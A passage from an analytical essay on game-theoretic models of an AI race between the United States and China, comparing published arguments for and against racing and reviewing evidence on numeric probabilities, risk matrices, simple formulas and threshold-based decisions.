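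((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is each country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If p is 0.9, C has to exceed F by at least 0.11 per round to offset that gain. It probably doesn't in commercial AI, where the company with the better product tends to get the customers.

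But countries that can change pace can also punish each other for accelerating. In a strategy called a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose the interim return per round is 1 for each country at the baseline, 1.5 for a country accelerating alone and 0.8 for each if both accelerate. If p is 0.9, keeping to the baseline is worth 15.0 and accelerating is worth 13.0, so the countries can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 0.5, keeping to the baseline is worth 7.0 and accelerating is worth 7.15, so the threat of punishment no longer sustains restraint.

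The threat works only while more rounds are likely and each country can detect the other accelerating. Abraham and colleagues hold p constant but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely in each round as technology advances. In that case, the threat would weaken just as the countries approached the most dangerous systems.

### The argument for racing

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an influential essay that the United States should try to reach superintelligence first. He considers controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, and that the greatest risks come from a tight race in which each side abandons caution for fear of the other. He says a healthy lead would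 give the democracies a margin for error.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a safety treaty would be unstable. He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, and so would be too tempted to break the treaty. In the post's notation, such a government would raise its estimates of both W and D. But if both double, W/(W + D) stays the same. For his argument to work, a growing belief in the power of AI has to increase the attraction of winning proportionally more than the fear of catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that it would.

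Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead is harder to fit into these models, because in both of them racing never lowers the risk. He thinks racing could make the United States safer by giving it time to spend on safety. For that to happen, the lead must grow even after China has responded, and the United States must give up some of it to work on safety. His claim that every month of lead will matter for safety gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The lead can also affect the thresholds, as it does in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

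### Two arguments against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the race advocates' main premises but argues that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could defeat every army, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a system would also threaten the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require extremely rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country.

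Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but say that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. This condition seems too weak, because the risk has to exceed W/(W + D). But they also assume that states care above all about survival. Under that assumption, a state that is safe when nobody builds has nothing to gain by winning, so W and the threshold are both 0, and any risk makes the game a stag hunt.

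The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what states are assumed to want. If a state also values wealth or dominance, and would gain a tenth as much from victory as it would lose in a catastrophe, the threshold is 9%, so the state does need an estimate of the risk.

In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the same assumption leads to the opposite choice. The United States estimates a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Katzke and Futerman assume that a Chinese victory is as bad as a loss of control, so the United States only has to compare 10% with 20%, and it builds. If a Chinese victory were only half as bad as a loss of control, and China were certain to keep control of its system, holding back would be as good as building.

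Katzke and Futerman recognise that a country needs some minimum confidence in its rival before it holds back. They don't calculate this minimum, but say it falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens, so imperfect inspections could be enough. This is right if the gap widens because racing alone has become more dangerous, but not if it widens because defeat has become worse. When the harm of defeat rose from 1 to 3 in the earlier example, the gap grew from 1.8 to 2.6, but the minimum confidence rose from 44% to 62%.

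Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate their argument with four payoff tables and warn readers not to place much weight on the numbers beyond their order. In the first table, which gives the race advocates' view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other side races 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

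They then argue that racing is much more dangerous than its advocates admit. It raises several largely independent risks, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. Laws and institutions adapt slowly, and a race gives them less time. A race also makes a lot of safety research less useful, because there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop. To represent this, they reduce the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1.

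The second table keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. That could change if racing alone were dangerous enough, but the table keeps the value of racing alone at 4. Most of the dangers the paper describes would also apply to a country racing alone, so its argument supports a bigger change than the one it makes.

Next they question whether winning would bring domination. The loser might be only slightly behind, and it could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. They therefore reduce the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. Strictly speaking, this is correct, but a country in this game still does equally well by racing if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. It should therefore race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back.

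The stag hunt appears only in the fourth table, where the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Any value above 3 would produce the same ranking, but not the same advice. The table below gives the minimum probability of the rival's restraint at which a country should hold back, in four games that all have the stag hunt ranking. (Katzke and Futerman's table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair, and the figures here follow that reading.)

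| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, fourth table | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| The same, with mutual restraint at 3.1 | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| Abraham and colleagues' model, with c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |

Neither Katzke and Futerman nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer their numbers as estimates. But someone judging whether a particular inspection system is good enough needs to know whether it has to provide 11% confidence or 91%, and the ranking doesn't determine which.

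### What the two-by-two games leave out

The post and the RAND model assume that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is certain to race should always race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case, partly because extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Whether the country should race depends on how much risk the second racer adds. If victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9, and a single racer creates a 20% risk of catastrophe, the country should race only if the risk with both racing is below 29%. Above 29%, each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back.

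Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply is that no country is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. This effect can't appear in a game with simultaneous moves, because neither country can respond to the other. It can appear if the rival sees the country's choice before making its own. At the 12% risk in the earlier example, a country that thought its rival was 60% likely to pause did better to build. If building would cut that probability to 30%, building is worth −0.82 and pausing −0.78, so the country should pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that restraint makes a rival "substantially less likely" to race, which could mean a change large enough to reverse the decision or one too small to do so.

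Talking about a race may have a similar effect to racing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essay, argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who share this concern, argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the two countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Their evidence was dated by 2026, when AI company employees described the pressure to race in *Pacing the Frontier*.

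The simple games also end with a winner or a catastrophe, and leave out what rivals might do to each other before then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that a country that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including a nuclear strike, so even growing confidence in victory could be dangerous.

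A modest chance of war can change the type of game. With W at 1, D at 9 and a catastrophe probability of 8%, building alone is worth 0.2, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If building alone also carries a 5% chance of a war half as bad as a catastrophe, its value falls by 0.225 to -0.025, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Adding sabotage as a strategy can also change the prediction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the more hopeful possibility that the threat of sabotage deters both countries from racing. They are undecided about it because such deterrence could buy time for safety research but could also escalate into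 nuclear conflict.

Experts on international security disagree about some of the quantities that the games treat as given. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take opposing views on speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when countries can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed causes the danger by encouraging developers to neglect safety and security. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country safely attack a nuclear power. If he is right, there is less to gain from winning the race and less to lose from defeat. Karl Mueller adds that a country may attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to gain such an ability.

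The authors also disagree about whether countries could gain the confidence that a stag hunt requires. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that conventional arms control is badly suited to AI, because its military and civilian uses look so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general and draw on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to explain it. But they think a superintelligence project would be an exception, because it would need enormous data centres that a rival could observe from outside. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to use much less computing power.

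## Numbers compared with words and rating scales

If inspectors report that a rival will "probably" keep an agreement, a government may still not know what to do, because the confidence it needed before holding back ranged from 11% to 91% in the stag hunts above. A number would be more useful, provided the inspectors can estimate it well enough for the extra precision to be meaningful. Researchers have tested this in other fields by comparing numbers with words, rating scales and rules of thumb. Numbers usually work better than vague language, but elaborate calculations from poor estimates can do worse than crude ones.

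### How readers interpret words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought the phrase would mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

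People who write a sentence together can also disagree about what it means. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, agreed with his colleagues to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had odds of about 65% in mind, but when he asked the others, their answers ran from 20% to 80% (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964). Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers gave percentages for such phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about most of the rest.

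An organisation can reduce the confusion by defining its words. The official American scale for intelligence reports has seven steps and defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. But a step can still be too wide for the decision. Release risks of 6% and 15% are both "very unlikely" on this scale. In the game between two AI companies, a company facing a 6% risk should do whatever it expects its rival to do, while one facing a 15% risk should wait regardless.

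### Rounding a million forecasts

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in such categories. They used forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In it, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

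They scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a category and scored it again. Rounding to two categories corresponds to using phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Rounding to three corresponds to using low, moderate and high confidence. The table gives the average increase in error, including for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

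| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| **Three** | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| **Seven, equal width** | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| **Seven, official scale** | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 25%, the middle of the lower of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much.

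For most forecasters, seven defined categories were nearly as good as percentages. The results were mixed for low probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to a single value, the median error across all forecasters fell by 0.5%, so the detail in those forecasts had added little or no accuracy. The superforecasters' median error, however, rose by 32%. Fine distinctions between small risks can therefore be informative, but mainly when they come from people with a proven record.

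The same rounding would erase the difference between the expert panel's median estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe this century. The estimates were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and both would become about 7%. A company that acted on 7% when its true release risk was 2% would wait, and get 4.94 instead of 7.8.

The study measured information lost in reporting a judgement. Every forecaster gave percentages, so it couldn't show whether people think better in numbers than in words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, addressed that question more directly with survey experiments on national security professionals. Professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first, contrary to critics' frequent worry that numbers make decision-makers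 overconfident. But professionals who had to estimate the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor forecasters. This suggests that a race model's numbers may pose a greater risk of overconfidence to the modeller than to the reader.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a compromise between words and numbers. Its user rates a danger's likelihood and its severity on short scales, and a grid combines the two ratings into a priority. Suppose a regulator calls a probability low if it is under 10%, medium from 10% to 40%, and high above that. It calls a loss low if it is under $10 billion, medium from $10 billion to $100 billion, and high above that. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the regulator multiplies the two scores:

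| | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk A** | 11% | $11 billion | 2 × 2 = 4 | $1.2 billion |
| **Risk B** | 9% | $1,000 billion | 1 × 3 = 3 | $90 billion |

The matrix ranks A first, although B's expected loss is about 74 times as large. It would also give B the same score as a 0.1% chance of losing $101 billion, which has an expected loss of $0.1 billion.

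Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that these faults are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more severe hazards are less likely, using a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

AI risks appear to follow this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050. The chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then is put at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even at 1%, the catastrophe accounts for about 8 million expected deaths, but it would fall in the lowest likelihood band of a matrix.

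How often a matrix misleads in practice depends on the hazards. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested one on infections from tainted blood, where the worse infections were rarer. They confirmed Cox's theoretical concern but found its practical effect limited, and they advised using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them. A better design may help. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases, but its users got only 11 of 18 comparison questions right.

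Cox assumes that correct probabilities and losses exist for the matrix to distort. If the regulator cannot tell whether B's probability is 9% or 0.09%, multiplying probability by loss will not help much. Writing both figures down would at least show that the ranking of A and B depends on which is right.

### Crude weights

Supporters of numbers can also cite decades of research comparing experts with simple formulas. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which both made predictions from the same facts, such as test scores and past grades. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes also tried equal weights and even random ones, after fixing whether each fact should count for or against. The table shows the correlation between each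 method's predictions and what happened, where 1 would be perfect. The fitted weights were tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois** | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **The same grades, judged at Oregon** | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
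| **Oregon students' later ratings by staff** | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the average judge in every row, and equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four. Fitted weights did better where there was plenty of data (861 patients and 11 test scores). For the grades, there were only 90 students and 10 facts about each. Dawes says fitting usually needs at least 15 to 20 cases per fact before it does better than equal weights.

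Crude weights work because moderate changes to them hardly affect the order of the predictions. If two facts are unrelated and equally variable, a score that counts the first twice as heavily as the second correlates at 0.8 with a score that does the reverse. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

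This supports asking experts about the parts of an AI race separately and combining their answers with a formula. This method can also keep questions of value apart from questions of fact. In 1974, Denver's police wanted to change the bullets that officers carried. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the experts to rate each bullet against those aims. They weighted the aims equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The bullet selected this way stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city adopted it.

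But even crude weights require the right facts and knowing whether each one counts for or against an outcome. Harford (2026) observes in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that choosing the variables already takes some expertise. Everyone knows that good grades count in an applicant's favour, but there is no such agreement about AI races. Aschenbrenner thinks racing can make the United States safer, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it adds to the danger.

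Good correlations also aren't enough for a decision that depends on a threshold. A university with 20 places only needs to rank its applicants correctly, but a company deciding whether to release needs to know if its risk is below the threshold. If a formula tripled every company's estimated release risk, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, but a company with a 3% risk would appear to have a 9% risk and would wait when it should release.

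### When optimising makes things worse

Investors face a problem closer to the race modeller's, because they also have to choose the best action using estimates. In theory, they should calculate the mix of assets with the best balance of return and risk. A simpler method is to put the same amount into each asset. Harford notes that Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for the theory, split his own pension contributions evenly between stocks and bonds.

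DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), describes the test. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the next month. They scored each method by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much that excess return varies. For funds covering sectors of the American stock market, the standard optimised portfolio scored 0.38 with perfect hindsight but 0.08 in the monthly test, where equal shares scored 0.19.

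To explain the failure, DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both return 8% a year on average, are equally volatile and move almost exactly together. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the calculated optimum is to put 635% of the money into the first asset, funded by short-selling the second to the value of 535%. The investor expects this portfolio to return 14.35%, but on average it returns 8%, the same as the equal split, with volatility of about 26% instead of 20%.

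The calculation selects the option with the highest estimated value, and that option often ranks first because its estimate is too high. Suppose an AI company has a plan that it knows is worth 5 and is considering nine new ones that are each really worth 4. Its estimate for each new plan is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If it considers only one new plan, it has a 50% chance of wrongly preferring it. If it considers all nine, it has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that seems to be worth 6. A race model that searches through hundreds of possible pause lengths is more exposed to this problem than one that only compares racing with pausing.

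More data would help, but DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of it to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. Optimising does better when there are few assets and the true gain from getting the mix right is large. The best method they tested used no estimates of average returns, which are especially hard to make, and did not allow bets against assets. A race modeller could similarly leave out the least reliable inputs and rule out extreme strategies.

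Kritzman, Page and Turkington defended optimising in 2010, replying that the fault was in estimating returns from short samples, an argument that Collins discusses in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison and found more methods that beat equal shares, although equal shares remained hard to beat. An investor who doesn't trust history can also use other information about expected returns. A race modeller has no long sample to use, and there is no obvious equivalent of equal shares in a race. Giving every outcome the same probability makes catastrophe 33% likely in a model with three outcomes and 25% likely in a model with four.

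### Playing out a race

Some researchers study AI races by asking people to act them out. Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, usually has four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, players use cards and dice, and a full game takes four to five hours. The developers say the companies usually end up racing each other, and that they emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. Government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system.

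Neither deception nor war is possible in the two-by-two games of the last section. A modeller can add them to the equations, but has to think of them first. Players under pressure may come up with them during a game, and one instance is enough for the modeller to add them. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, also told Axios that the strength of the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. This is another reason to doubt models that treat a country as one player with fixed preferences.

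The game can't show how likely these outcomes are. If a war broke out in 5 games out of 40, that wouldn't mean the chance of a real war is 12.5%. The players aren't risking their lives or their companies, and many probably came because they were already interested in AI risk. The designers also decide which actions are available and what the dice can do, so their own guesses about probabilities are built into the game. Changing one rule at a time would be more useful. If racing became much rarer when teams could inspect each other's projects, that would be some evidence that inspections reduce racing, but it wouldn't show how much they would reduce it in the real world.

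### How far the evidence applies to AI

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that anyone could give a meaningful probability to a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the usual reply, that every event is unique in some way and its probability depends on which other events it is grouped with. The tournament partly supports this reply, because people forecast unique events such as elections and nuclear tests better than chance and in useful detail.

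But the tournament's forecasts were made an average of only 76 days ahead, and participants could practise on hundreds of questions with clear answers, which is impossible for AI catastrophes. Friedman and colleagues found that people who had answered more questions, or had taken a one-hour course in probability, could make finer distinctions, while education and mathematical ability made no detectable difference.

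The probabilities in AI race models are also finer than the tournament could test. The average superforecaster could usefully divide the scale from 0% to 100% into about 11 equal steps, the lowest being 0% to 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If 0.08% is right, a catastrophe would occur about once in 1,250 such periods, so its absence by 2030 would be almost no evidence of which estimate was better.

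Dawes faced a similar objection, that his results might not hold for important outcomes far in the future. He answered that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should deteriorate faster than human judgement. His answer also applies to AI, because a lack of feedback makes verbal arguments less reliable too. It is therefore a reason to use wide ranges of numbers rather than go back to words like "likely".

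Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against events, and their recent record is poor. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. One surprise proves little, but AI researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier, whereas good forecasters should be surprised in both directions. The year by which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

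So the superforecasters' skill with small probabilities in world politics didn't carry over to this question about AI. Their mistake doesn't show whether they also underestimate the chance of catastrophe, because a person can underestimate the speed of progress and still overestimate its danger.

Even a question with a near deadline needs careful wording to be scored. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, but someone who had predicted only that governments would "probably step in" could have claimed to be right.

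Race models are even harder to check because most of their probabilities are conditional on what each country chooses. Two countries can combine racing and pausing in four ways, but only one will happen, so the estimates for the other three cannot be tested.

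## Thresholds as a model's output

A decision-maker can sometimes do without a forecast if they know the threshold at which their decision would change and have good evidence of which side the true value is on. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes a property company that doesn't know what rent its flats will bring in. The investment is worthwhile at any rent above $800 a month, and less desirable flats in the area rent for $900, so the company should go ahead.

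The 4.6% release risk in the first example is a threshold of the same kind. But there is no comparable case to look at, as there was with the neighbouring flat, so the evidence about whether the true risk is above or below 4.6% is much weaker.

### Judging a side instead of a value

American regulators call this method break-even analysis. When an agency can't put a price on a rule's benefits, it calculates how large they would have to be to cover the costs. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, agrees that it is easier to judge which side of a cutoff a risk falls on than to give a single figure for it. For example, someone may be able to say that a risk is between 10% and 20% without being able to say that it is 15%.

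Under a formula used in medicine, a doctor who can't run any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. The W/(W + D) threshold for building superintelligence has the same form. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so a doctor who knows only that the probability is between 20% and 60% knows enough to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) stress in *The threshold model revisited* that the threshold also depends on the patient's values. If the patient minds the side effects twice as much, the threshold in this example rises to 18%.

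Some reviewers of medical evidence now define certainty using thresholds. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* explains that, in the GRADE system, certainty of evidence can mean confidence that a treatment's true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold.

A threshold is less useful when nobody can tell whether the true value is above or below it. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars. It expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. For the rule to break even, the benefits it couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. At the $9 million that officials then used for a statistical life, that equals 17 to 39 lives. Sunstein recommends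 such comparisons, and they help, but two people who accept the arithmetic could still disagree about whether the rule was worth its cost.

Farber is more sceptical. Agencies use break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make an estimate, and he doubts they will be much better at setting upper and lower limits. An official who has approved similar projects for years without a disaster may come to treat the risk as zero. Farber also points out that even when the harm is probably below the threshold, there may be a small chance that it is far above it. Suppose the company with the 4.6% threshold thinks there is an 80% chance that its release risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The risk is probably below the threshold, but the average risk is 6.8%, so the company should wait.

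### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives its main results as thresholds. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that pausing is against each country's own interest, whatever its rival does. The paper calculates how costly a loss of control would have to be to make that false. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both countries, whichever loses control. The safety level, s, is a winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth, and is 0 at parity. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how closely the result follows the countries' relative strength.

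If the rival's safety level is s′, a country's expected utility is

EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

The first bracket is the value of winning, and the second is the value of losing. P is the country's chance of winning when both countries choose the same strategy. Racing while the other country pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ, and pausing while the other country races divides them by e^B.

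Setting the expected utility of pausing equal to that of racing gives two thresholds for C. Above the cooperation threshold, a country does better to pause if its rival is pausing:

C = (1 − P) × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Above the unilateral threshold, it does better to pause even if its rival is racing:

C = (1 − P) × sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) − 1

(The paper misprints a step in deriving the second formula, but the formula itself is correct.)

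At parity P is 0.5. If W is 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, then B is 1.5 and the thresholds are:

Cooperation: 0.5 × 6.67 × 0.777 − 1 ≈ 1.6

Unilateral: 0.5 × 5.67 × 3.48 − 1 ≈ 8.9

If σ is 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

It is hard to judge directly whether a government's C is above 8.9, but the standard gamble makes this easier. When W is 1, a country facing certain defeat would accept a gamble between catastrophe and victory if the chance of catastrophe were no more than 1/(1 + C). That limit is 39% for a C of 1.6 and about 10% for a C of 8.9. An adviser who thinks the government would accept at most a 20% chance should set C at 4. With σ at 0.1, that government would pause or race according to what its rival did. With σ at 0.2, it would pause in both cases.

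### The four worlds

The paper sorts possible situations into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria). The table gives the range of C for each world when W is 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1. In the last column, the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both countries choose the same strategy.

| World | Stable outcome | C at parity | C with a lead of 0.2 |
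|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| **Subversion** | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

At parity, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma and Trust is a stag hunt. With a lead of 0.2, Preemption is no longer a prisoner's dilemma because the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, although the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does.

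Subversion can occur only when one country is well ahead. The frontrunner will probably win anyway, so it gains little by taking risks. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. If C is 2, that gain outweighs the danger for the laggard, and the frontrunner still does better to pause than to race too.

A large lead also makes a mutual pause easier to secure. At parity, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome when C is above 8.9, but with a lead of 0.2 the threshold falls to 3.6. Above that threshold, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does better by pausing too. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a healthy lead gives a country room to be careful, though it doesn't show that racing is a good way to get one.

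In the Trust world, as in any stag hunt, a country's best choice also depends on how likely its rival is to pause. When the countries are at parity and σ is 0.1, a country should pause if that probability is at least 79% when C is 2, or at least 31% when C is 4.

### How much the other inputs matter

A threshold for C is only as reliable as the values of W, s and σ used to calculate it. The next table shows the threshold at parity for different values of these inputs.

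| W | Risk if a racer wins | σ | Lone racer's chance of winning | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Doubling σ cuts the unilateral threshold to a quarter of its value, but σ is the input readers are least able to judge. It has the same unit as the capability gap, which the paper gives no way to measure, so nobody can check whether σ is nearer 0.1 or 0.2.

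The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and concludes that this uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. But at parity, if both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of winning whatever σ is. A larger σ lowers the thresholds only because it reduces how much a country gains by racing alone. In this model, a government should therefore have a high σ if it thinks racing would barely improve its chance of being first, even if it is sure that superintelligence is possible.

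The lone racer's chance of winning is therefore easier to ask about than σ. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, use a similar method for clinical trials. They calculate how far a trial's result would have to shift before a different treatment looked best, without assuming anything about what might have biased it. If even a large shift would leave the recommendation unchanged, doctors needn't worry much about bias in that trial. In the race model, a government with a C of 4 and a rival that is racing should pause if a lone racer's chance of winning is below 73% and race if it is above.

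The safety level causes a different problem. Doubling the risk from 15% to 30% lowers the cooperation threshold from 1.6 to 0.6, as expected, but it also raises the unilateral threshold from 8.9 to 21.3. A country whose rival is racing must therefore fear catastrophe far more before it will pause, even though racing has become twice as dangerous.

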